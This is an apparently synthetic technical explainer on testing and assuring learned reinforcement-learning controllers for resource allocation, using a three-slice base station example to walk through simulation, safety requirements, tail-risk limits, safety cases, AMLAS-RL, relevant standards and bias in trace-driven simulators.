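# Testing and Safeguarding Learned Controllers for Resource Allocation: Simulation, State Estimation, Verification and Monitoring

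## What a learned allocation controller is and why it is first tested in simulation

A resource allocation controller is a program that repeatedly divides a limited resource among competing demands. It might divide radio capacity among groups of phone users, processors among computing jobs, or beds among patients. Engineers have traditionally written these programs as explicit rules. In a learned controller, a training procedure produces the rule instead, usually as a small neural network whose numerical weights the procedure adjusts over many rounds of trial and feedback. Researchers call this rule a policy.

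Learned controllers are attractive because they can perform better than hand-written rules. On wireless links whose capacity keeps changing, the standard hand-written rule for Internet senders can leave 30 to 40 per cent of the capacity unused, according to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), while a learned controller used 93 per cent of one such link. But nobody wrote the learned rule down, so an engineer can't read it to find out what it will do with an input that never came up in training.

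### The control loop

The running example is one mobile base station with 30 resource blocks, the smallest units of radio capacity it assigns. The station serves three network slices, which are shares of the network that the operator reserves for users with similar needs. One slice carries emergency calls, one carries video and one carries sensor readings. Every tenth of a second, the controller sets how many blocks each slice gets until its next decision. If it assigns all 30 blocks, there are 496 ways to divide them among the slices.

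At the start of each loop, phones and sensors report the quality of their radio channels, and the station counts the data waiting in each slice's queue. The reports arrive late and as averages, so the next step is to estimate present conditions. The controller then outputs an allocation, say 6 blocks for emergency calls, 18 for video and 6 for sensors. Over the next tenth of a second, some data get through, some wait and new data arrive. The station measures the result, and the loop repeats.

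The state of the system is the set of facts that determine how it will respond, such as the true queue lengths and channel quality. The observation is the information the controller receives, which can differ from the state. Suppose that one block carries 60 kilobits per period over a clear channel and 20 over a poor one, and that 240 kilobits of emergency traffic are waiting. Four blocks would empty the queue over a clear channel. If the callers have just moved behind a building but the latest report still shows a clear channel, the controller allocates four blocks based on that report. Only 80 kilobits get through, and 160 stay in the queue along with whatever arrives next.

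The operator already has a hand-written rule for this job, the baseline, and needs a reason to replace it with a learned controller. The baseline gives the emergency slice enough blocks to clear its reported queue, plus two spare, then splits the rest between video and sensors in proportion to their queues.

### Reinforcement learning and its formal model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and feedback. At each step the program receives an observation and outputs an action, here an allocation. It then receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. For the base station, the reward might be the amount of data delivered minus a penalty for data that wait too long, with the heaviest penalty for delayed emergency traffic.

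Training begins with a network whose actions are close to random. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) describes one common method. The trainer runs the policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average in that situation, and shifts the weights to make the better actions more probable. Mao and colleagues also add a bonus for randomness, large at first and smaller later, because training can otherwise settle on an early pattern of actions before the policy has tried the alternatives.

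The formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, whatever happened earlier. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

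$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\right].$$

The discount factor, γ, sets how far into the future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, the value Mao and colleagues use, rewards matter for roughly the next hundred steps. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, which suits allocation poorly because a queue that builds up now can cause harm later.

Most live controllers receive only part of the state, which makes the model a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *QGym* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), an open-source simulator of queueing problems, defines the state as the clock time, every queue length, the time left until each next arrival and the time left on each service in progress. The observation contains only the clock time and the queue lengths. A hospital, for example, can count the patients waiting for a bed but can't look up exactly when the next one will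 arrive.

### What these controllers allocate and the harm they can do

In job scheduling on a computing cluster, the controller assigns waiting jobs to machines with limited processors and memory. Chen, Xu and Wu (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Resource Multi-Machine Job Scheduling*, trained such a controller to reduce average slowdown, which is a job's completion time divided by the time it would ideally take. In their simulations it beat simple rules such as running the shortest job first. But the same wait increases slowdown more for a short job than for a long one. A one-minute job that waits nine minutes has a slowdown of 10, while a one-hour job that waits nine minutes has a slowdown of 1.15. A controller can therefore improve the average by running short jobs ahead of long ones, and a long job may wait for as long as short ones keep arriving. This safety problem,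 called starvation, can leave one user with nothing even when average slowdown is low.

In radio slicing, the field of the running example, the typical harm is overload. A slice receives more traffic than its blocks can carry, data queue up, and the operator breaches its service agreement with that slice's customer. Overload blurs the picture on a video slice and may cause a call to fail on an emergency slice.

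A cooling controller in a data centre sets fan speeds and the flow of chilled water. It must keep the temperature below a limit, above which servers slow down or shut off. Heat builds up over minutes, so a setting that saves power now may push the temperature over the limit several decisions later, and the last action before the alarm may not be the one that caused it.

Managing patient flow in a hospital involves the same mathematics. One of the QGym test cases models inpatient wards, with eight classes of patient and eleven pools of beds and staff. The danger is a queue that never stops growing. If ten patients a day need a bed and the controller's assignments make room for only nine and a half, the queue grows by one patient every two days, which a one-day test would hardly reveal. Chen, Li and colleagues found that a standard, unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm failed to keep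 queues stable. After a change drawn from queueing theory, the algorithm outperformed the classical rules in 77 per cent of their test cases, though it still struggled on the larger and more realistic networks.

### Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS

Much of the safety research on learned controllers in networking studies the same few systems. One of them is Pensieve, by Mao and colleagues, which picks the quality of streamed video. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. Before each download, Pensieve selects one of six bitrates, from 300 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. Its inputs are the speed and duration of the last eight downloads, the amount of video in the player's buffer, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the number of chunks left and the previous choice. The reward adds up picture quality and subtracts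 penalties for stalls and for jumps in quality. In one version, the penalty for one second of stalling equals the quality reward for a chunk at the top bitrate. In tests by Mao and colleagues, Pensieve raised average viewing quality by 12 to 25 per cent over the best existing method.

Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data into the Internet. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, gave it three measurements from each of the most recent intervals: whether delay is rising or falling, how the current delay compares with the lowest so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its output raises or lowers the previous rate by a small percentage. Training maximised

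$$10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. That sum has no term for anyone else on the link, and training had no one else on it either, only a single sender. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names the resulting worry, that Aurora might become a "bandwidth hog" which keeps raising its rate and starves the other senders.

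*Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues, 2023) presents CMARS, an allocator designed to give each slice the fewest radio blocks that satisfy its service agreement. CMARS handles the slices one at a time. For each, it receives measurements such as channel quality, queue length and traffic, summary figures for the other slices, and the number of blocks still free. It then outputs a number of blocks for that slice and leaves the remainder for the next, so the total can never exceed the supply. An early slice could still take nearly everything, so CMARS shuffles the order at every step and makes each slice's reward depend on how all the slices perform. It treats breaches of the service agreements as a separate cost with its own limit, rather than as part of the reward, so that training can't simply accept breaches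 in order to use fewer blocks.

One of the CMARS test scenarios is nearly the same as the running example. It has 30 blocks and three slices, one for low-latency traffic, one for mobile broadband and one for machines, but CMARS divides the blocks every 50 milliseconds, twice as often as in the example. In simulations of the four scenarios in that group, CMARS had 80 per cent fewer breaches than earlier methods and used 20 per cent more resources. Its discount factor is only 0.4, so a reward five steps ahead counts for about one per cent of an immediate one, and in practice CMARS optimises over about a quarter of a second.

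Pensieve and Aurora are closely related to allocators, but each takes a share of a connection for one user rather than dividing a supply among several. A finding about Aurora's sending rate is therefore evidence about allocators only by analogy, and somebody has to check the analogy each time. Researchers often study the two systems because the materials are open. Jay and colleagues released Aurora's code and training environment, and Pensieve's network recordings come from public American and Norwegian datasets. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) have since published the trained models for all three systems that they analysed in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. These neural networks are tiny by current standards, which makes exhaustive mathematical analysis conceivable. The smaller 30-block CMARS model has about 2,700 weights.

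### Why trial and error belongs in a simulator

An untrained controller that picked at random among the base station's 496 allocations would give the emergency slice fewer than four blocks in 24 per cent of periods, or more than twice a second. The callers in the earlier example needed four blocks even over a clear channel. Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues likewise argue against training from scratch on a live network, because random actions lead to poor service and broken agreements. Methods that limit breaches during training reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the largest CMARS experiments, breaches were common early in training and became negligible only later.

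Learning from an existing controller's logs avoids live experiments, but the logs contain only what that controller did. They probably don't include a case where video gets 25 blocks during a surge of emergency calls, for example. A simulator can create that case on demand. It can also replay the same hour under the baseline and under the learned controller, and it runs much faster than real time. Pensieve's simulator calculates how long each chunk of video would take to download at the recorded network speed, drains the playback buffer by that amount, adds the new chunk and logs any stall. It can simulate 100 hours of video in 10 minutes.

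One problem with simulation is that the simulator differs from the real system. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that no simulation captures every feature of a real system. The congestion controller Aurora did badly on links with a delay of one millisecond because real packet processing added noise that its training simulator lacked. Simulated training can also underrepresent important conditions. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) notes that Aurora's training traffic started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, so congestion was mostly low, although a congestion controller matters most when congestion is heavy.

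The second gap is in the information the controller receives. The simulator holds the true state in memory, where any part of the test program can read it. This helps with scoring, because the tester can count exactly how long each simulated call waited. But if the controller also receives exact values, such as true queue lengths, a perfect result would only show that it can handle an easier task than the one it will have in service. There it will work from what *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls delayed and aggregated telemetry, and from whatever estimate, or belief state (a probability for each possible state), engineers can build from it.

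### Verification, validation and monitoring

Verification checks whether a controller meets its stated requirements, either by mathematical proof or by a large set of tests. Both methods are only as good as the requirements. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues checked their controllers for robustness, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, and for monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in the expected direction when one input rises. They note that a network that outputs the same action for every input can satisfy both. For example, a base station that always allocates ten blocks to each slice would pass both checks but leave the callers behind the building, who need twelve, waiting.

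Validation checks that the requirements and the models are right for the real use. In the CMARS experiments, for example, the service agreement for low-latency slices limits the average queue per user, to 50 kilobits at the middle service level, because queue length affects delay. Verification checks whether the controller keeps the average below that limit, while validation checks whether doing so means that every emergency caller gets through. It probably doesn't, since an average over twenty callers can hide one whose data never move. Validation also covers the simulator, because a proof or test result about simulated traffic is of little use if real traffic behaves differently.

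Monitoring checks, during service, whether the assumptions behind the earlier work still hold. Lu and colleagues list it among the things production networks need, along with rollback (returning to an earlier version). In the CMARS simulator, new low-latency users arrive independently of one another, at an average of 20 a minute. A motorway pile-up breaks that assumption because many people call at once for the same reason. A monitor that compares actual arrivals with the assumed pattern can raise an alarm while the emergency queue is still short. The trained network gives no such warning, because it still outputs three ordinary-looking numbers for an unfamiliar input.

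## Setting the safety requirements and the argument for meeting them

Engineers can't prove, test or monitor anything about the emergency slice until someone has written down what counts as a failure, how often failures may happen and under what conditions that limit must hold. These requirements come from an analysis of harm.

### From hazards to requirements

The vocabulary comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline for equipment that could hurt people if it malfunctions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an unchanged adoption of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. At the base station, the worst harm is that a caller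 can't get help in time, and one hazard is emergency data stuck in a queue.

Engineers often search for hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They take each quantity in the system, apply guide words such as "none", "less", "more" and "late", and work out what each deviation would do. For the emergency allocation, "less" covers the case where the callers behind the building need twelve blocks and get four. "Late" covers a correct allocation that takes effect after the backlog has formed. "More" covers an emergency slice that holds blocks it doesn't need while sensor readings wait.

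In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) apply this process to a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. In their HAZOP, they found that spending a total of about 20 timesteps in those zones could put the goods at substantial risk. They required the vehicle to reach its goal with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

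Each number in a safety requirement needs a justification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to provide it, using a car's stop-sign detector. The method starts from the number of signs per 1,000 miles that a careful human driver might miss, converts it into a probability of missing any one sign, and then allows for the many camera frames in which each sign appears. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres of a sign.

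The same arithmetic can be done in reverse to check a proposed limit. Suppose the operator accepts late emergency data in one ten-minute episode out of 10,000. A year has 52,560 such episodes, so one station would fail about five times a year, and a network of 1,000 stations about 14 times a day. Testing the controller can't settle whether that is tolerable, because the answer depends on how a failure affects a caller.

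### Limits on single decisions and limits over time

A hard limit applies in every period, without exception. If $a_e$, $a_v$ and $a_s$ are the blocks for emergency calls, video and sensors, the capacity limit is

$$a_e + a_v + a_s \le 30.$$

Requiring at least six blocks for emergency calls leaves 325 of the 496 ways to use all 30 blocks. Ordinary code can enforce this minimum and the 30-block total by checking three numbers, so these are the easiest requirements to guarantee.

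The wording of a requirement still matters because the controller's information may be out of date. Suppose the emergency slice must get its six blocks "when it has traffic". If a call begins just after the latest report, the controller has no record of it. The operator can reserve six blocks at all times, which leaves a fifth of the station's capacity unused whenever nobody is calling. Or the operator can reword the requirement to apply only when the latest report shows traffic, and accept that a new call may wait until the next report. Under that version, a missing or old report should count as traffic.

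Some harms build up over many periods. A queue is stable if its long-run average length stays finite,

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[Q_t] < \infty,$$

where $Q_t$ is its length in period $t$. No finite test can observe that limit. Engineers can instead require something measurable, for example that whenever the video queue exceeds 20 megabits, it shrinks on average over the next ten seconds. Queueing theory connects such conditions to stability, under further technical assumptions.

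Fairness limits guard against starvation. One common measure is Jain's index,

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the fraction of its demand that slice $i$ receives and $n$ is the number of slices. The index equals 1 when all the fractions are equal. But if emergency calls get everything they ask for, video gets nine tenths and sensors get one tenth, the index is still 0.73, and nobody could tell from that figure that the sensors have almost stopped reporting. A cap on the longest wait of any sensor reading is easier to interpret.

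A limit on how fast allocations change prevents the controller from moving blocks back and forth, which could make video players keep switching picture quality. But the limit can conflict with the emergency requirements. If no slice may gain more than four blocks per period, raising the emergency allocation from 6 to 18 takes three periods, or 300 milliseconds. The limit therefore needs an exemption for any change that gives blocks to emergency calls.

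### The operating envelope

No allocator can always meet all these limits. Over a poor channel, the station's 30 blocks carry 600 kilobits per period. If emergency callers send 700 kilobits per period, their queue grows whatever the controller does.

The operating envelope is the stated range of loads, faults and measurement errors for which the operator claims safety. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing such limits into a contract for each learned component. The contract lists assumptions, such as sensor quality and bounds on delay, and the properties the outputs should have while those assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the component should report an unknown or degraded status instead of passing on its output as normal. Paterson and colleagues list the conditions for their stop-sign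 detector, including four levels of rain, four of fog and signs up to half hidden, and require the same accuracy across all of them.

Bounds on measurement error determine which failures the operator has promised to prevent. The phones behind the building reported three times their channel's true capacity. If the envelope assumes that true capacity is at least half the reported value, it excludes this everyday event, and a controller could pass every test without ever being tested on it. To cover the event, the envelope must include true capacities as low as a third of the reported value.

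The safety requirements should also set a bound on delay. Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Open RAN*, review controllers for Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from separately made parts with open interfaces. In Open RAN, the control loop for slicing takes roughly 10 milliseconds to one second. They point out that communication and computation delays make the observed state differ from the state in which the action takes effect. The bound should therefore cover the whole path from the measurement to the new allocation, because a controller that computes its answer in a millisecond is of little help if the measurement it uses is 400 milliseconds old.

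The operator must also decide whether a limit applies on average across the envelope or under each condition within it. The vehicle that Imrie and colleagues tested spent an average of 15.5 timesteps in unsafe zones over 500 trials with random starting positions. Over 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, the average was 23.5, above the limit of 20. Both kinds of start were possible in service. For a base station, a motorway pile-up is comparable to the close start. People depend on the emergency slice during a pile-up, but pile-ups are rare, so an average over all hours would mostly measure quiet hours.

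### Limits on the average, the episode and the tail

The standard way to include a limit in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost $c_t$ to the rewards and asks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]\le d.$$

CMARS, the slice allocator described earlier, treats breaches of its service agreements as a cost of this kind. A common training method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls while it is below. This lets the designer specify how much cost is tolerable instead of guessing how large a penalty would keep the cost at that level.

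The weakness is that $d$ limits an average over episodes. Suppose a ten-minute episode at the base station has 6,000 decision periods, and the cost is 1 for each period in which emergency data are late. Let γ be 1, so that all periods count equally, and let $d$ be 60, or 1 per cent of periods. Controller A is late in 60 scattered periods of every episode. Controller B is never late in 99 episodes out of 100 and is late in every period of the other one. Both satisfy the constraint, but in that episode B leaves callers without proper service for ten minutes.

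| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Average late periods per episode | 60 | 60 |
| Episodes with more than 60 late periods | none | 1 in 100 |
| Average late periods in the worst 1% of episodes | 60 | 6,000 |

A limit on each episode distinguishes A from B. The limit is $\Pr(C > m)\le\delta$, where $C$ is the number of late periods in an episode. With $m$ at 60 and $\delta$ at one in 10,000, A passes and B fails. But this limit treats an episode with 61 late periods the same as one with 6,000. To control how bad the worst episodes are, the operator can also limit the average number of late periods in a chosen worst fraction of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk. The last row of the table gives it for the worst 1 per cent.

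Testers can easily check an average by mistake when the requirement applies to each episode. Imrie and colleagues wrote that the vehicle would not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps, then judged the requirement met because the mean time per mission was 15.94 over 1,000 trials. But the mean would also be about 16 if the vehicle spent 5 timesteps in the zones on four missions in five and 60 on the fifth. They did not report how many missions exceeded 20. Similarly, a detector could satisfy the stop-sign requirement of "95 per cent of frames" while missing one sign in twenty entirely.

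A constrained Markov decision process can express a per-episode limit if the designer sets the cost of an episode to 1 when any emergency data were late and to 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a failed episode, and $d$ can be set to 0.0001. Training is difficult, however, because a controller that just met this limit would produce one non-zero cost in 60 million decisions, which gives the training procedure almost nothing to learn from.

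Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe But Not Sorry* that these methods depend on a safety critic, a second network that estimates future cost, and that critics learn poorly from sparse or noisy costs. Their own critic is more conservative where it is uncertain, especially if the predicted cost is also high. On one simulated driving task, it reduced the mean cost per episode from 5.65 with a standard critic to 5.05, and also increased the reward. The lower mean is progress, but it doesn't show how high the cost was in the worst episode.

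The training constraint and the safety requirement don't have to be the same formula. A designer can train the controller with a strict limit on a frequent event, such as a late period, and check the per-episode requirement in a separate test campaign.

### Requirements for the base station

The table below sets out requirements for the running example. The operator would have to justify each figure from its own hazard analysis.

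| | Requirement | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The three slices together get at most 30 blocks in every period. | Hard |
| R2 | Emergency calls get at least 6 blocks whenever the latest report shows emergency traffic, is missing or is more than 200 ms old. | Hard |
| R3 | The probability that any emergency data wait longer than 300 ms during a ten-minute episode is at most 1 in 10,000. | Per episode |
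| R4 | When the video queue exceeds 20 megabits and emergency calls need no more than 6 blocks, the video queue shrinks on average over the next ten seconds. | Stability |
| R5 | No sensor reading waits longer than one minute. | Fairness |
| R6 | No slice gains or loses more than 4 blocks per period, unless the change gives blocks to emergency calls. | Rate of change |

The envelope has four bounds. Emergency traffic averages at most 240 kilobits per period over any one second. A block's true capacity is at least a third of the reported figure. Reported queue lengths are within 10 per cent of the true ones. Every allocation takes effect within 200 milliseconds of the measurements it is based on. R3 applies under every traffic pattern within these bounds, including a sudden surge.

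R2 helps with R3 but doesn't guarantee it. Six blocks over a poor channel carry 120 kilobits per period, so the 240 kilobits waiting behind the building would clear in two periods even if the controller never detected the change in the channel. But if 240 more kilobits arrive in every period, the backlog grows and breaks the 300-millisecond limit within a second. Meeting R3 then depends on whether the learned network allocates more blocks soon enough.

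### The safety case

Once developers have set the safety requirements, they can use a safety case to argue that the system meets them. Paterson and colleagues describe a safety case as a body of evidence and an argument, which people can examine and dispute, linking that evidence to a claim about the system's safety in a particular operating context. Safety engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence supporting those. The tree also records the context and the assumptions.

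The main claim for the base station is that this version of the controller meets R1 to R6 at this station and within the stated envelope. The supporting claims might look like this.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 hold in every period. | A short program outside the network corrects any allocation that would break them. | A test of the program on every possible input, and a check that no allocation can bypass it |
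| R3 holds throughout the envelope. | Failures were rare enough in simulated episodes, including surges and misreported channels. | Test results from a team that did not train the controller |
| R4, R5 and R6 hold. | Long simulated runs showed no growing queue, starved slice or forbidden jump. | Queue, waiting-time and allocation records from those runs |
| The simulator predicts this station's behaviour well enough. | Its predictions match recordings that its builders did not use. | Measured errors, compared with the margin by which the controller passed |
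| The station stays inside the envelope, or a fallback takes over. | A monitor checks each bound during service. | Site measurements, and tests of the alarm and the switch |

The evidence for R1 and R2 can be nearly complete. If the network proposes a whole number from 0 to 30 for each of the three slices, there are 29,791 possible proposals. The latest report has three possible states, since it can show traffic, show no traffic, or be missing or old. A computer can test all 89,373 combinations in moments. R3 is much harder to support because its evidence depends on the simulator. If simulated calls never arrive in a rush, thousands of successful episodes provide little evidence about a pile-up. The number of episodes needed is a statistical question for the test campaign.

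The whole case also assumes that the hazard analysis found the right hazards. Paterson and colleagues state this assumption at the top of their argument, where a reviewer can challenge it. If the analysis overlooked late reports, for example, a controller could satisfy every other claim in the case and still fail the callers.

### AMLAS and its extension to reinforcement learning

Engineers at the University of York developed a procedure called AMLAS for building such cases. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published its initial version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The procedure has six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If a stage fails, the team may have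 to return to an earlier one.

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL, the version by Imrie and colleagues, replaces the data sets with three plans. The developers follow a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers don't see and so can't train for. The simulator takes over the role of the data, and the team has to justify that it matches the real system and covers the operating conditions.

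The vehicle reached its goal in 60.2 per cent of the developers' 1,000 trials, just above the required 60 per cent and close enough that luck could explain the pass. The independent team's random trials gave 60.8 per cent, and its mathematical analysis of a simplified probability model, built from 5,000 more runs, gave 60.4 per cent. The vehicle fell short of the requirements only in the trials that began near the obstacle, where it reached its goal 57.6 per cent of the time and spent too much time in unsafe zones. The problem probably did not show up in the simplified model because few of the random runs used to build it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise their plans.

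The published formulas also contain mistakes that show why somebody should check the translation from words to mathematics. In the vehicle's state model, 2 stands for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the formal requirements swap them. Read literally, they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so a crash would add 10 points. The low collision rates suggest that the software used the intended versions. A verification tool would not have caught the mistake in the requirements, because it checks whatever requirement it is given.

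This demonstration was done only in simulation, and Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle perfectly. They leave tests on a physical robot to future work. The controller never passed verification. The case is good evidence that independent, targeted tests can catch an unsafe controller, but it provides much less evidence about how safe a controller would be after passing all six stages.

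### What standards and rules require

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on a safety function, a function that keeps equipment safe against a specific hazardous event. Level A1 covers AI that makes automatic decisions inside such a function. At level C the AI is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separated enough to have no effect. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, extra methods can fill the gaps for Class II, and no known methods reduce the risk enough for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. Learning during operation is acceptable only at level D, so a controller that keeps training in service could not have a safety role.

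This classification favors designs in which safety does not depend on the network. If the network alone sets the capacity for emergency calls, and the operator treats that decision as a safety function, the network's use is level A1. A separate program that enforces R2 would probably move the network to level C for the hazard of a slice with no blocks. The network would still affect whether R3 is met, unless a fallback could clear the emergency backlog in time without the network.

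A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report's descriptions into requirements. According to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use it together with existing safety standards. Part 3, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

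The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Its preamble describes these components as directly protecting infrastructure, people or property without being necessary for the system to function. A network can't function without some allocator, so a slice controller may fall outside that description even though emergency calls depend on it. An operator would need legal advice on whether the controller counts as high-risk.

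The telecommunications rules are more direct. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for Open RAN, requires a model to be trained and tested before deployment, according to the specification notes in *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*. The same notes list offline training as compulsory, even for reinforcement learning. 3GPP, the organisation behind the main mobile-network standards, also requires that a model be "trained, validated and tested before deployment", and its management workflow places an emulation phase between training and deployment. But 3GPP leaves the models outside its scope, and neither rule sets a pass mark for testing, so the operator has to set one, such as the one in 10,000 in R3.

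## Building a simulator and checking it against the live system

Most of the evidence for R3, the limit on late emergency data, will come from simulated episodes. The operator so needs a simulator that responds to the learned controller as the real station would, even when the controller takes actions that the baseline never took.

### Choosing a kind of simulator

A discrete-event simulator keeps a list of upcoming events, such as the next data arrival and the next allocation. It jumps to the earliest event, updates the queues, draws a time for the next event of that kind and repeats. QGym, by Chen and colleagues, works this way and can take its arrival times from real data.

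A trace-driven simulator models one part of the system and replays recordings for the rest. Pensieve's simulator, for example, models the video player and replays recorded network speeds. A learned simulator is a model, often a neural network, fitted to logs to predict what the system will do next.

Hardware emulation runs real equipment and software in an artificial environment. Colosseum, an emulator for Open RAN, combines hardware that imitates the radio channel with complete 5G software, as Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and colleagues (2026) explain in *ONDT*. This setup can reveal timing and interface faults that a model of queues doesn't contain. If it runs in real time, however, 10,000 ten-minute episodes take 69 days. Pensieve's simulator, which runs 600 times faster than real time, would simulate the same amount of time in less than three hours.

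A digital twin is a simulator kept matched to one particular running system by live measurements, though engineers also use the term more loosely. ONDT (O-RAN Digital Twin) connects Juniper's control software to a Keysight radio network emulator. In its main test, Catalan-Cid and colleagues emulated 72 hours of traffic with up to 1,000 active users, using load patterns from an operator's records of three sites. Control programs switched cells off in quiet hours. The aim was to show that measurements, decisions and commands passed correctly through the whole chain, not that the emulated network behaved like the real sites. Because the load came from recordings, ONDT in this test was closer to trace-driven emulation than to a digital twin in the strict sense. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, found no earlier Open RAN twin that continuously recalibrated itself against live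 measurements.

| Approach | What it models | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-event simulation | Arrivals, service and queues, from written rules | Writing the rules and finding realistic arrival and service times | Effects that nobody wrote down |
| Trace-driven simulation | One component, with recordings for the rest | Collecting recordings from a live system | How the rest would react to a different controller |
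| Learned simulation | Patterns in logged data | A large and varied log | Situations missing from the log |
| Hardware emulation | Real software and radio equipment in set scenarios | Special equipment and slow runs | User behaviour outside the scenarios |
| Digital twin | One site as it is now | A constant data feed and repeated recalibration | Conditions the site has not yet met |

An operator can combine these approaches. For the base station, a fast simulator could run the thousands of episodes that R3 requires, and an emulator could run a few hundred to check that each allocation reaches the radio equipment within 200 milliseconds.

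### How a recording can mislead

Trace-driven simulation assumes that the recording would have been the same under the new controller. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) calls this the exogenous trace assumption, where "exogenous" means unaffected by the controller. It uses "bias" for the error that results when this assumption is false.

Video streaming provides a simple example. A player holds $b$ seconds of video in its buffer and downloads a chunk of size $s$ at speed $c$. The chunk adds $T$ seconds of video, so the new buffer level is

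$$b' = \max\left(0,\ b-\frac{s}{c}\right)+T.$$

If the download time, $s/c$, is longer than $b$, the buffer empties and the video stalls for the difference. An ordinary trace-driven simulator takes $c$ from the recording and $s$ from the new controller. But the recorded speed partly depends on the chunk sizes the old controller chose. An Internet connection starts slowly and speeds up as it detects how much capacity is available, so a small chunk may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed.

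Suppose a link carries 8 megabits per second and each download loses half a second to this slow start. A 2-megabit chunk then takes 0.75 seconds, and an 8-megabit chunk takes 1.5 seconds.

| | Small chunk (2 megabits) | Large chunk (8 megabits) |
|---|---|---|
| True download time | 0.75 s | 1.5 s |
| Speed in the recording | 2.67 Mbit/s | 5.33 Mbit/s |
| Download time predicted from the other chunk's recording | 0.375 s | 3.0 s |

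If the old controller chose small chunks, the recorded speed is 2.67 megabits per second. Each chunk contains 2 seconds of video, and a new controller requests a large one when the buffer holds 2.5 seconds. Using the recorded speed, the simulator predicts that the download will take 3 seconds, stalling playback for half a second and leaving 2 seconds in the buffer. The download actually takes 1.5 seconds, so playback doesn't stall and the buffer rises to 3 seconds. An engineer relying on the simulator would reject a controller that works well.

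The opposite error is worse for safety. If the old controller chose large chunks, the simulator predicts that small chunks will download in half the time they actually take, so a controller that uses them will look safer than it is.

Alomar and colleagues found this bias in data from more than 230,000 sessions and 56 million chunk downloads on Puffer, a Stanford research website that streams live television. Puffer randomly assigns each viewing session to one of several algorithms that choose the video quality. They left out the sessions that used BBA, a hand-written rule that chooses based on how much video is in the buffer, and tried to predict BBA's buffer levels by replaying sessions recorded under a different rule, BOLA2. The predictions resembled BOLA2's buffer levels more than BBA's.

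A neural network trained on the logs made the same mistake, because it also took the recorded speed as an input. In a simulated job-scheduling test, a network of this kind had to predict how long a job would take on a different server. Its training data included each job only on the server that ran it, so the network could not learn how much faster or slower the other servers were.

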